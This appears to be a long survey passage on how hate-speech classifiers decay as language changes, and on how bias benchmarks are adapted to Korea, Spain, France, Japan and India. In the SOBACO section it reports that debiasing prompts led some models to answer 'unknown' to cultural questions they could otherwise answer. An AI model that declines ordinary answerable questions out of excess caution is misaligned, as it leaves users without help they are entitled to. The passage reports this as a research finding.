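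In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 Chinese expressions that look harmless but have a toxic use, such as "Android" for a person of low status or poor taste. They then tested several systems on 490 toxic sentences containing such expressions. Perspective detected 5.9% of them, GPT-4o 55.8%, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 85.8% and Gemini 3 Flash (from late 2025) 91.8%.

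Newer models therefore do much better, but recent knowledge may not be the only reason. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model from 2024, detected 62.1%, more than GPT-4o, which suggests that the amount of Chinese training text matters too. The test can't show how Gemini would handle insults coined after it was trained.

### Old words that became insults

Some insults are old words that have gained a derogatory meaning while keeping their innocent one. Franzese and colleagues built a word list, HALTT, to study such words. "Snowflake", for example, still means a flake of snow, so a filter that blocked the word would also block weather reports that use it.

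The team began with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive words. They kept words that have both a neutral and a derogatory sense in Wiktionary and that appear in both American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. Further limits on length and frequency reduced these to 2,503. A small language model then judged each word's definitions without seeing the word, which left 522. Finally, two Gemini models judged each word once as a linguist of the early twentieth century and once as a modern one. The team kept the 23 words that only one of the two linguists would call offensive, and a manual check reduced these to 19, including "ratchet", "tart" and "curry".

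Franzese and colleagues hid the words at one stage because language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as having always been so. This is the reverse of the error an outdated classifier makes when it applies old meanings to new text. A model might flag a medical report from 1910 for the word "retarded", which was then a clinical description. Franzese and colleagues cite earlier work for this tendency and do not measure how common it is. *The dynamics of meaning through time* (2025) found that models vary widely in how well they interpret past meanings, and that the quality of the training data and specialised training matter more than model size.

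HALTT could be used to test classifiers, but Franzese and colleagues have not yet done so. The choice of words is also somewhat arbitrary, since two runs of the same Gemini model agreed on only about 20% of them. The team therefore pooled ten runs per model. All 19 words became more offensive over time, partly because old newspapers rarely printed insults. The list therefore can't be used to test whether a classifier detects that a word has become less offensive.

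### Which remedies work?

Retraining on recent posts is the best-supported way to limit the decline. In the Italian project, the performance of classifiers retrained on recent months declined less than that of classifiers trained only on the older tweets. Adding the older tweets to the recent ones helped the simpler classifier but made the BERT model worse.

Even a small update can help. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, updated a classifier of English comments with 800 newer examples, mostly ones it was likely to get wrong. On comments from 2017, recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% and accuracy from 81.5% to 83.3%. Part of the gain may come from a new threshold, which they set using newer comments for the updated classifier but not for the original.

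Xin and colleagues report that 800 randomly chosen examples raised recall only to 85.0%, but the comparison with the selected examples is doubtful because the two tests don't seem to have used the same comments. Dividing missed toxic comments as a share of all comments by missed toxic comments as a share of toxic comments gives the proportion of the test that was toxic, which is 50% for the selected examples and 33% for the random ones.

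Larger models score better overall, but they are not necessarily less sensitive to new words. The average F1 of mT0 in *Hatevolution* rose from 0.40 for the smallest version to 0.52 for the largest. In the word-pair test, the largest version of another model, FLAN-Alpaca, changed its answer for 14.1% of the pairs, compared with 4.0% for the next size down.

Adversarial training data, which people write to fool a classifier, did not help either. A RoBERTa classifier trained on one round of such data had an average F1 of 0.598 on the Reddit posts. Versions trained on later rounds scored 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592. The tricks people invent for an experiment may have little in common with how language later changes.

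Updating a word list takes fewer resources than retraining a classifier. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) reports that updated lists detected hate speech better than the originals, and it also combines lists with a BERT model. Words like "snowflake" require some combination of this kind, because a list alone doesn't account for context.

A classifier can also look words up. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the web for unfamiliar expressions, which raised detection from 62.1% to 92.9%. The same training without search raised it to 87.6%, so most of the gain came from the 1,595 training examples. Search helped more with expressions that the original model had not recognised, raising detection from 85.2% to 94.1%. However, the test favours search because the team used search results to decide which expressions counted as toxic.

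Operators of large language models can also put an up-to-date definition in the prompt. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), which tests how models handle reclaimed slurs, argues that such definitions are as static as rules fixed in training and can't keep up with fast-changing slang. Definitions in a prompt are much quicker to rewrite than trained rules, but someone still has to notice that they are out of date.

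### How would a maintainer notice?

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of recent posts every month and count the hateful ones the classifier missed. This takes a lot of labelling because hateful posts are rare. *HateDay* found that an average of 0.7% of Twitter posts were hateful. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 posts would include about seven hateful ones, and missing one more would lower recall by about 14 percentage points.

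Xin and colleagues therefore monitor several signals at once. In the 2017 comments they studied, the overall change in the text was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below their alarm level of 0.30, so a maintainer watching only that measure would have had no warning. But attacks on identity groups rose by 3.3 percentage points and missed toxic comments by 1.2, and both increases set off alarms. The alarm level for overall text was probably too high, since the measure reached only 0.28 when the team switched to a completely different dataset.

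Alkhalifa and colleagues found that a maintainer can estimate future decline without labels from future years. The maintainer can extrapolate from the decline over a short labelled period, or measure how much of the vocabulary in newer, unlabelled text already appears in the training data. Both methods suit gradual drift, and neither would have helped the German newspaper anticipate the pandemic in 2019.

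None of these checks shows whether the vocabulary or the norms have changed. The sentence pairs in *Hatevolution* measure only vocabulary, because both sentences in a pair mean the same thing. The splits by Jin and colleagues mostly measure vocabulary and topics, if each dataset's annotators applied one standard throughout. The German labels could reflect either vocabulary or norms, because they record moderators' decisions at the time. One error in the Chinese test was clearly about norms. The model correctly identified a phrase as referring to gay films but classified the sentence as safe, while the labels treated distributing such films as illegal.

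To measure a change in norms, a newspaper could ask its current moderators to judge old comments whose meaning is still clear. If they reject many that their predecessors accepted, the old labels need revising before anyone retrains a classifier on them. The newspaper would also need to know how often two groups of moderators disagree when they judge comments at the same time, since even random groups of raters disagreed on 19% of the CREHate posts.

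## Whose definition of bias should apply when local norms differ?

When people in two countries understand a sentence the same way but disagree about whether it is biased, somebody has to choose whose definition a model should follow. Some researchers want one standard for every country, based on human rights, and others would leave the decision to local people. A mixed view is that the wrong is the same everywhere but takes different local forms.

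### How exported definitions go wrong

In *You Reap What You Sow*, Talat, Névéol and colleagues (2022) object to testing multilingual models with translated American benchmarks. For example, they consider the claim that parental leave is for mothers a stereotype in the United States but not in Sweden, where parents share the leave. This example shows that a stereotype can be common in one country and rare in another, but not that the two countries need different ideas of fairness. A program that denied a Swedish father leave because of his sex would still treat him unjustly.

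For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. Fairness tests usually assume that each record describes one person. In India, women often borrow phones, and male heads of household often answer surveys on women's behalf. A model could therefore pass a gender fairness test even though some of the data labelled "women" came from men.

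Ideas of fair treatment can also differ. The Indian constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas for Dalits, Adivasi and other disadvantaged groups, whereas the US Supreme Court has banned various quotas. Suppose an Indian college requires 70 points from Dalit applicants and 80 from others. A bias test that changes only the caste of an applicant with 75 points would count the different outcomes as discrimination. Nearly all the interviewees discussed reservations as a way to make algorithms fairer.

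### One standard for every country

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) also object to Western researchers building their own values into systems that people use worldwide. They propose an explicit standard with wider support, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 and which includes freedom from discrimination. Its drafting committee had members from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union as well as Western countries. Prabhakaran and colleagues also cite support for human rights in African, Islamic and Confucian thought, and point out that indigenous movements and Arab Spring protesters have claimed these rights for themselves.

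A relativist would object that moral norms vary too much for any universal list of rights. Prabhakaran and colleagues answer with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality". On this view, human rights are a minimum that protects people from threats common to modern societies, and communities can add to it. Another objection is that human rights are a form of neo-imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that Western states have sometimes used human rights for political ends, but reply that anti-colonial movements have used them to resist foreign control.

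The standard's main weakness is that it is so general. An annotator can't tell from a right to freedom from discrimination whether a particular sentence about mothers is biased. Some treaties are more specific. The UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women commits states to working against customs based on "stereotyped roles for men and women". But India declared that it would apply this commitment in line with its policy of not interfering in a community's personal affairs without that community's consent. So even under a treaty, how much protection people get can depend on local judgement.

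### Leaving the decision to local people

Local people know which words and customs express prejudice. They also have to live with a system's decisions, which gives them a better claim to set its norms than a foreign company has. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) points out that even the guardrails that stop models from producing stereotypes reflect the values of their developers, who are typically Western.

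The Chinese benchmark McBE partly follows this approach. Lan and colleagues took examples from American, French and Russian datasets only if they counted as biased in Chinese culture. For this purpose, they defined bias as beliefs or behaviour that contradict mainstream values, cultural norms or the law in Chinese society. Under that definition, a prejudice that most people share might not count as bias. In practice they applied it less strictly, since their category for sexual minorities goes beyond the law.

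Local developers may also know little about the people their systems affect. Experts interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues described Indian AI engineers as largely men from privileged castes and classes. The developers of one face recognition service, which police used in eight Indian states, tried to reduce bias by retraining a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars. Most of those stars are light-skinned, so they represent the population poorly. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that such adaptation can be "window dressing". They chose interviewees who work with marginalised groups, and much of what they report about engineers is therefore second-hand. But the Indian model BharatGPT did rate Dalits lower in the matchmaking experiment.

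### The same wrong in different forms

On the mixed view, bias is always the unjust treatment of people because of their group, but the groups and stereotypes vary. Associating Dalits with sewage in India and people from Henan with theft in China would be two forms of the same wrong. Sambasivan and colleagues want global approaches that reflect local needs, but accept that some principles apply only in particular contexts. Talat and colleagues want definitions of fairness to draw on input from the communities a system could harm.

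The mixed view is close to the human rights position of Prabhakaran and colleagues, who also want communities to build on a common minimum. But it puts more weight on affected groups when deciding what counts as a violation.

Caste quotas in college admissions are a difficult case. An upper-caste applicant whom a college rejects because of a quota can complain of unjust treatment because of caste, just as a lower-caste applicant can. Asking everyone who feels harmed would therefore not settle the matter. Someone still has to judge which group's disadvantage the rules should correct, and Indians and Americans who agree that discrimination is wrong may disagree about which group that is.

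### When the local majority shares the prejudice

Suppose most people in a country believe that a religious minority is violent and don't consider this a prejudice. If a benchmark's developers ask local raters whether the claim is biased, most will say no. The developers will then discard the example, or a classifier will learn to label the claim harmless.

On a small panel, majority voting can override the only rater from the group being judged. For part of the Indian benchmark *IndiBias* (2024), two Hindu raters and one Muslim rater judged whether pairings of a group and a trait were stereotypes. Under majority voting, the two Hindus could have outvoted the Muslim on every claim about Muslims. In New Zealand, *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (2023) used three raters, one of them Māori, to judge how generated texts portrayed ethnic groups.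 All three agreed on only 96 of 285 texts, but that figure doesn't show whether it was the Māori rater who differed.

A larger, more representative panel can make the problem worse because it more reliably reproduces the majority's view, including its prejudices. Muslims, for example, are about 14% of India's population. If developers draw five raters at random, Muslims will be the majority on about 2% of panels. With 25 raters, the chance is less than one in 100,000.

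Some evidence suggests that raters' stereotypes affect their labels. For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) had 857 American adults rate the warmth and competence of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and women, and then label seven posts about each group. Each extra point for a group's competence, on an eight-point scale, went with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group, or about 23% more over the whole scale. Warmth made no significant difference. The researchers had picked posts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the effect may be smaller for clear cases.

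Only some targeted groups see much more hate than outsiders do. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared raters from targeted groups with other raters of the same posts. The differences were mild or moderate in most cases, but large for transgender people and considerable for older people and Mormons. A majority panel may therefore judge reasonably well for some groups and poorly for others, and we can't tell which from its votes alone.

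The human rights position works best for this case in principle, because a minority's rights don't depend on the majority's approval. But somebody still has to label the sentences, and local raters may share the prejudice while foreign raters may not recognise it.

Deferring to local judgement fails here if "local" means the majority. Defenders of deference can reply that the minority is local too, but then they need a rule for whose judgement counts on which question, and the majority can't set that rule.

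The mixed view supplies such a rule by giving special weight to the people a statement targets. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, likewise argue that a crucial question for hate speech detection is whether a statement offends the group it targets, even if that group is a small share of the raters. The rule works only if developers have recognised the group. Its members can also disagree with one another or accept the stereotype themselves.

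### Does debiasing remove cultural knowledge?

Even when people agree on a definition of bias, removing it may have drawbacks that depend on the culture. A model that avoids every conclusion about a person's age, sex or rank may also fail to understand ordinary customs. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) introduces SOBACO, a Japanese benchmark built to measure this problem.

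SOBACO has 11,952 questions about age, gender and social rank, half testing bias and half testing cultural common sense. Each bias question is paired with a cultural question that differs by one sentence. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki are a couple, one male and one female, and the model has to say which of them is female. The bias version adds that Suzuki was violent towards Sato. The right answer is "unknown", and the stereotyped answer is Sato. The cultural version instead adds that Sato celebrated Shichi-go-san at the ages of three and seven. The festival is for girls of those ages and boys of five, so the right answer is Sato.

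Yamamoto and colleagues tested ten models with an ordinary prompt and four debiasing prompts:

- a warning to avoid biased answers
- a request to give a reason for each option before answering
- a request to pick out the stereotyped option and explain it before answering
- a request to answer, then answer again without stereotypes

When bias scores fell, accuracy on the cultural questions tended to fall too, by up to 75% of its original level. Across the 40 combinations of model and debiasing prompt, the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.610. For a test of general common sense, with questions such as which city is the US capital, the correlation was only 0.029.

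The test design partly explains that contrast. The general test has no "unknown" option, so it can't detect when a model has become reluctant to answer. On SOBACO, "unknown" is the right answer to every bias question but to only about 2% of the cultural ones. The table shows how often four of the models chose "unknown", first with the ordinary prompt and then when asked to answer again without stereotypes.

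| Model | Bias questions | Cultural questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 58% → 94% | 25% → 84% |
| Swallow 70B, instruction-tuned | 50% → 84% | 24% → 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% → 47% | 7% → 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 79% → 83% | 17% → 23% |

With the prompt, Llama's accuracy on cultural questions fell from 52.6% to at most about 18%, given how often it answered "unknown". A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so Llama still had its knowledge of Japanese customs but had stopped using it. GPT-4o-mini chose "unknown" equally often on both kinds of question, so the prompt had made it more cautious without helping it to recognise stereotypes.

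When Yamamoto and colleagues trained Swallow, a Japanese version of Llama, on BBQ questions about disability, nationality, appearance and religion, its bias score and cultural accuracy both fell. The model may have lost knowledge, or it may have learned from BBQ to answer "unknown" more often.

The trade-off may be avoidable. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the test trained to reason before answering, had the highest cultural accuracy (66.6%) and separated the two kinds of question fairly well even without a debiasing prompt. Stronger reasoning models have appeared since, so the losses in the older models are a poor guide to current ones.

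*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* found a comparable pattern in GPT-4. The social norms it wrote for different countries were less stereotyped than those written by people, but more generic. When GPT-4 was asked instead to predict whether people from a given country would agree with a norm, the stereotypes reappeared.

### When common sense is a gender norm

One could reply to Yamamoto and colleagues that losing some of this common sense is not a problem. Shichi-go-san sets different ages for girls and boys, so a model that works out Sato's sex from it is relying on a gender norm. SOBACO's instructions to raters list a similar inference, that Sato is the woman since Sato has taken childcare leave, as an example of a claim that might be biased. In Japan, both inferences would be right more often than not, so if accuracy alone made an inference common sense, the one about childcare leave would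 also count.

Lan and colleagues distinguish cultural differences from bias. They describe a cultural difference as a neutral variation in behaviour or belief, rooted in facts or probabilities, whereas bias harms a group, often by assigning it a role that keeps it at a disadvantage. They class the statement that Sichuan's cooking is spicy as a cultural difference, the claim that everyone from Sichuan loves spicy food as a stereotype, and the claim that people from Henan are often petty thieves as bias. In another of their examples, a model should think a man who goes to a mosque is more likely to be Muslim than Christian, and this does Muslims no harm.

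Childcare leave is a harder case than the mosque example, where the inference is both probable and harmless. Women do take more of this leave, which makes the inference look like a cultural difference, but an employer who acts on that expectation may avoid hiring women. The inference is then both probable and harmful, and Lan and colleagues don't say which feature should prevail. The 1979 convention would support treating it as a stereotyped role, but a Japanese panel could decide either way.

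SOBACO's panel of three women and one man kept an item if at least three of them approved it. The panelists checked whether the bias items were stereotypes and whether the cultural items were plausible, but they did not check any item for both, so a cultural item could also be a stereotype. Yamamoto and colleagues warn that an unbalanced panel can mistake a biased statement for common sense.

The same problem arises when researchers use local people's answers as the target for a model. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compared the personality differences that models attribute to men and women with those that psychologists find in people. In Chinese, DeepSeek's gap in emotionality was 0.11 standard deviations, while the gap among people in Hong Kong was 0.65. DeepSeek fails if it should describe local people accurately, but succeeds if it should not expect women to be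 more emotional. In Korean, Claude's gap was 2.04, about five times the corresponding human figure, which is too large by either standard.

Whether an inference is acceptable can also depend on how it is used. A translator of a Japanese novel needs to know that a deep bow often signals respect for a superior, and may need to guess that a parent on childcare leave is the mother. There is no good reason for a program that ranks job applicants to make that guess about a parent. SOBACO tests only what a model infers, so its results can't distinguish a model that understands a gender norm from one that would apply it to a job applicant.

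## What can replace or repair a fixed definition?

Retraining a classifier on recent posts, or erasing an attribute across several languages as IMSAE does, keeps a tool working but leaves its list of groups unchanged. Developers have also tried to change the list or do without one by adapting an existing test, asking residents which stereotypes they encounter, looking for associations in the model itself, or telling the model which culture applies.

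### Adapting an American test

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) adapted BBQ for South Korea in *KoBBQ*. Four of them, all native Koreans, first sorted the American templates. They dropped those that did not fit Korea, such as one about Americans' obsession with guns. In others they kept the stereotype but changed its target, as with drug use, which BBQ links with poor people but Koreans link with rich people. The remaining templates needed only local details, such as the supermarket E-Mart instead of Walmart. The team also wrote new templates, mostly in four categories that BBQ lacks: region of origin within Korea, education, family structure and political orientation.

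They then asked 100 South Koreans, balanced by age and gender, which group each stereotype applied to in Korean society's view. This wording partly avoids the problem of a majority that shares the prejudice, because respondents can report a stereotype without calling it unfair. The team discarded any stereotype that more than half of respondents said did not exist. The survey checks cut the templates on sexual orientation from 25 to 12. Jin and colleagues infer that Koreans hold a narrower range of stereotypes on that subject, but most respondents may not know the stereotypes that a small minority hears.

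*ESBBQ and CABBQ* (Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues, 2025) later sorted BBQ in the same way for Spain. The table shows how many templates kept their American target, how many needed a different or wider one, and how many the teams dropped. The Korean figures for the first two categories leave out templates that failed the survey checks.

| Attribute | Spain: same target | Spain: changed | Spain: dropped | Korea: same target | Korea: changed | Korea: dropped |
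|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 28 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Disability | 23 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 23 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Socioeconomic status | 22 | 3 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| Physical appearance | 20 | 1 | 4 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Sexual orientation | 14 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Religion | 5 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Race, ethnicity and nationality | 10 | 41 | 4 | 0 | 33 | 17 |

American stereotypes about gender, age and disability carried over to both countries almost unchanged. Those about religion, race and nationality mostly did not, and no Korean template on race or nationality kept its American target. A developer with little money would therefore do best to spend it first on religion, race and nationality.

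Adaptation also changed the scores. Jin and colleagues compared their adapted version with a machine translation of the same templates, using six models from 2023 and two kinds of template. When the text did not contain the answer, bias, measured on the same scale as in ImplicitBBQ, was higher with the adapted version in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On the templates that kept their target, GPT-3.5 scored 0.183 with the adapted text and 0.120 with the machine translation. When the text did contain the answer, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 80% of the time with the adapted text and 66% with the machine translation. The machine translation probably confused the models, which hid some of their bias.

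The models showed the most bias on the newly written Korean templates when information was missing, but they also answered those templates most accurately when the text gave the answer. Poor comprehension therefore can't explain the bias, and a translated American test would have missed it.

The French version needed fewer deletions. For *French CrowS-Pairs* (2022), Névéol, Dupont and colleagues translated the 1,508 American sentence pairs by hand and dropped only 41 as untranslatable or too American. They cite the idea that police officers love doughnuts as a stereotype unknown in France. They changed names in 361 pairs, and "Mexicans love to cook tacos" became a sentence about Moroccans and couscous. They also repaired faults in 150 of the original pairs, far more than they dropped for lack of a French equivalent. One faulty pair contrasted "poor" with "white" instead of "rich".

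To add French stereotypes to the test, the team invited volunteers to submit them online. Over two months, 26 people sent in 229 statements, and 210 went into the test after about ten hours' work. This took little work, but the calls for volunteers went out through the French research community, and one person supplied 45 statements. Three of the four models tested preferred the stereotype less often in the new French pairs than in the translated ones. With only 210 new pairs, most of these differences could be due to chance, so the French results don't confirm the Korean finding that local items reveal more bias.

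A test adapted for one country is hard to compare with a test adapted for another. *MBBQ* (2024) solves this by keeping only stereotypes that hold across English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, which excludes any that are specific to one place. Even countries that share a language may need separate tests. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) describes a test for Bangladesh, although an Indian version of BBQ already existed in Bengali, because the Indian version covers Indian society.

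### From a survey answer to a test question

Adaptation starts from stereotypes that Americans thought of. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues also asked people in Spain to describe negative stereotypes they had heard, seen or suffered. They posted the survey on social media and contacted associations of protected groups. The 705 answers contained 752 usable mentions of 289 different stereotypes.

Suppose that some respondents say people from a certain region are lazy. The claim then goes through these steps:

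1. The team gives all answers that express the idea the same wording and counts them.
2. The stereotype stays if it appears at least three times, or twice if at least one respondent has been affected by it. Only 63% of the stereotypes passed.
3. If BBQ has no matching template, the team writes at least two in Spanish. In one, two colleagues, one of them from the region, might share an office where a report is late.
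4. At least four of 17 Spanish residents read each new template and pick the question that best matches the stereotype. The team discards the template if they disagree.
5. A professional translator produces the Catalan version.
6. A program generates the test items. The text can leave the culprit open, name the colleague from the region or name the other one. With two questions (who is lazy, and who is not) and two orders of mention, that makes 12 items.

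The finished test has 323 templates, 110 of them new, and 27,320 items in each language. It includes a 35-template category for Spanish regions.

The second step gives extra weight to people whom a stereotype has hurt, much as the mixed view recommends. But respondents came disproportionately from majority groups, and a stereotype that only one member of a small minority reported would still be excluded. The 17 residents checked only whether questions matched their stereotypes, so the evidence that the stereotypes were common in Spain comes from the survey and published sources.

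Local training did not make a model less biased on this test. Salamandra 7B, a model from Barcelona trained mainly for Spanish and Catalan, was the most accurate of the instruction-tuned models when the text contained the answer, but it also relied most on stereotypes when the text did not. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues suggest that it may have learned Spanish prejudices along with the language.

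*SHADES* (2025) covers many more places in less depth. It has just over 300 stereotypes from 37 regions, or about eight per region, compared with the 323 templates for Spain alone. The stereotypes are translated into 16 languages and come with templates for generating more items. Native and fluent speakers collected and checked them, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Stricter tests can use even fewer of them. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) needed sentences that name the group first and the trait second, with a trait that does not depend on the group. Of 304 stereotypes, 194 qualified in English and 158 in Chinese. SHADES is therefore more useful for showing that a stereotype exists somewhere than for measuring a model's bias in one region.

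### Letting a model reveal its associations

People can report only the stereotypes they notice, so another approach is to examine the model or its training text first and write the list afterwards, as Borah and colleagues did with their regional topic pairs. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to debiasing with a method called HEIMAT.

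HEIMAT first gives the model a sentence about a person in an everyday setting and collects the group words that the model finds most likely there. Further prompts make the model list related groups. The program then builds versions of the sentence that differ only in the group, and compares what the model predicts next, such as the person's job. If p₁ to pₙ are the predictions for n groups and p̄ is their average, training minimises

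L = (1/n) × sum of D(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that "nurse" has a probability of 0.8 and "doctor" 0.2 after "woman", and the reverse after "man". The average is 0.5 for each job, and L is about 0.19. L reaches zero only when the predictions for women and men are identical.

On the American CrowS-Pairs, BERT's preference for gender stereotypes fell from 58.0% to exactly 50%, the ideal score. Scores on general language tasks hardly changed. The French results are less convincing. The table shows how often CamemBERT, a French model, preferred the stereotype before and after the team treated it for gender and race bias.

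| Bias | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 57.4% | 50.7% |
| Gender | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Race | 53.0% | 41.7% |
| Nationality | 62.5% | 37.9% |
| Physical appearance | 58.3% | 63.9% |
| Disability | 62.1% | 77.3% |

The overall score looks almost ideal because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The score for race, one of the two attributes treated, ended up further from 50% than it began. French CrowS-Pairs has 460 pairs on race, too many for chance to explain a score of 41.7%. The disability score is based on only 66 pairs, but it changed by the equivalent of ten pairs.

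HEIMAT also depends on more advance decisions than its description suggests. Someone has to specify the kind of bias, so caste bias will be found only if someone thinks of caste. Another language model, DeepSeek, writes the prompts and is supposed to supply suitable details for each culture. The groups come from the tested model's most likely words, so a group that the model rarely mentions may never appear.

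The formula counts every difference between groups as bias, even a harmless one such as the link between Christians and churches. Lan and colleagues do not settle how to tell harmless associations from prejudice, so a person still has to review the associations before training removes them.

Whoever replaces or repairs a fixed definition brings in another point of view. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models wrote open-ended stories in ten languages, which yielded 1,580 associations between groups and traits. The 247 people who rated these associations were all in the United Kingdom, so the ratings came from one country even though the stories were in ten languages.

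### Telling a model which culture applies

A single model can serve many countries if it can switch between their norms. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured which countries a model defaults to when a writing prompt names none. Answers from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, most resembled the United States in 33.1% of cases and the United Kingdom in 26.9%.

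The team then changed the model's internal numbers directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses those numbers as thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one topic. From 4,334 statements about 22 countries, they found the features that best reveal which country a text is about. For a target country, they took the average feature values, subtracted the average for the other countries, and converted the result into a direction v in the model. While the model writes, its internal vector h becomes

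h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Projection deletes a direction, whereas steering adds one.

Two language models judged the results. On how well the text fitted the culture, steering beat the prompt "I am from [country]" in 48% of comparisons and lost in 24%. Using both together beat the prompt alone in 55%. But the team had set α for each country to the smallest value that outscored the prompt on cultural fit, which gives steering an advantage in that comparison. For Egypt, steering without the country's name won five of 25 comparisons and lost 11, while steering with the name won 13 and lost five.

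A model can fit a culture better without becoming less biased. The feature shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey concerns olives, and one of the features specific to Russia concerns sanctions and geopolitics. Strengthening such features could produce a caricature, as Khanuja and colleagues warn. The study did not test whether steered models treat people more fairly.

Most operators can change only the prompt. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four acceptable answers, each typical of a different culture among the 12 in the study. When the prompt gave no location, British and American answers made up about 35% of all choices, and Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian answers 3% each. When the prompt stated the user's location and asked for a locally appropriate choice, the models picked the matching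 answer 50% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing. The success rate was lowest for Northern Nigeria (40.8%), Ethiopia (48.5%) and Assam, a state in north-eastern India (54.7%).

Arora and colleagues conclude that prompting widened the gap between well-represented and under-represented cultures in every model. However, they seem to compare shares of all choices before prompting with success rates after it. Each culture appeared in about a third of the questions, so the Northern Nigerian answer's 3% share of all choices means that models picked it about 9% of the time when it was available. Adding the location and instruction raised that rate to 41%. Measured in success rates, the gap between the four best-represented and the three worst-represented cultures was about 30 points before prompting. The published gap after prompting, 15 to 19 points, already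 looks like a difference in success rates. If so, prompting narrowed the gap. Even with location cues, users from under-represented cultures still get the most wrong answers.

In another condition, Arora and colleagues gave the models a fact about the culture behind each answer but no location, and the choices hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the models' preferences are deeply entrenched. But the facts gave no reason to prefer one culture, so the result doesn't show whether facts help when the model is also told where the user lives.

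### Is a country a culture?

All these methods divide the world into countries, regions or languages. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) objects that national borders do not enclose uniform cultures, that a few annotators cannot represent a whole group, and that taking a majority vote assumes agreement where people disagree. It reviews prominent benchmarks and flags six for equating countries with cultures and 16 for treating a few annotators as representative.

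The objection also applies to the better tests. KoBBQ used 100 respondents per question, far more than a few annotators, but still combined their answers into one Korean view. The Catalan test is a translation of the Spanish one, so it measures Spanish stereotypes in Catalan, not what Catalan speakers in particular believe.

One practical reply comes from Khanuja and colleagues, who used countries because data was available but point out that their method works with any label, such as a region or community, for which someone collects data. That data can be expensive to collect. A survey like the Korean one needs 100 people per question, so repeating it for ten communities would take 1,000 people per question.

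Another reply is that the country is a sensible unit for some purposes, because laws and public services are often national. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept this, but recommend treating the nation as one layer among several, recording disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote, and involving social scientists and the communities concerned from the start. Their criticism is a reason to divide a country further where it matters, as the Spanish team did with regions. It doesn't support using a translated American test instead, since that has the same faults and was made for a different country.

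### A record for one deployment

Developers can at least write down their assumptions. Gamboa and colleagues found that most benchmark teams had not done this. For example, if a letting agency in Valencia, Spain, wanted a language model to choose which applicants to invite to view a flat, its record of assumptions might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place and language | City of Valencia, applications in Spanish |
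| Date | Word lists and ratings from November 2026 |
| Attributes | Gender, age, disability, religion, sexual orientation, ethnicity, nationality, Spanish region, family structure |
| Nationalities tested | Spanish, Moroccan, Romanian, Colombian |
| Seed words | *inquilino–inquilina* (male and female tenant), *marido–mujer* (husband and wife), *español–marroquí* (Spanish and Moroccan), and similar pairs for the other groups |
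| Raters | 200 residents, with at least ten from each minority tested; answers recorded by group, with no overall majority vote |
| Local check | 400 past applications, each rewritten so that only one attribute changes; an open question to residents about whom landlords turn away |
| Review date | May 2027, or earlier after a change in housing law or a complaint about an unlisted group |
| Result showing that the definition does not fit | Invitation rates for all listed groups lie within 2 points of one another, but the rate for a group that residents name and the list omits is at least 5 points lower |

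If the model invited far fewer Moroccans than Spaniards, the agency would know that the model was biased and that the definition had worked. The definition fails when the model passes the test but still treats people unjustly.

Suppose the model invites between 214 and 220 of the 400 applicants, whichever listed nationality the applications give. In answer to the open question, four residents report that landlords avoid Venezuelans. When the agency changes the nationality to Venezuelan in the same 400 applications, the model invites 184, or 46%, which is at least 7.5 percentage points below the rate for every listed nationality. The agency should then add Venezuelans to the list, ask Venezuelan residents what else it has missed, and stop using the model's choices until it has repeated the test.
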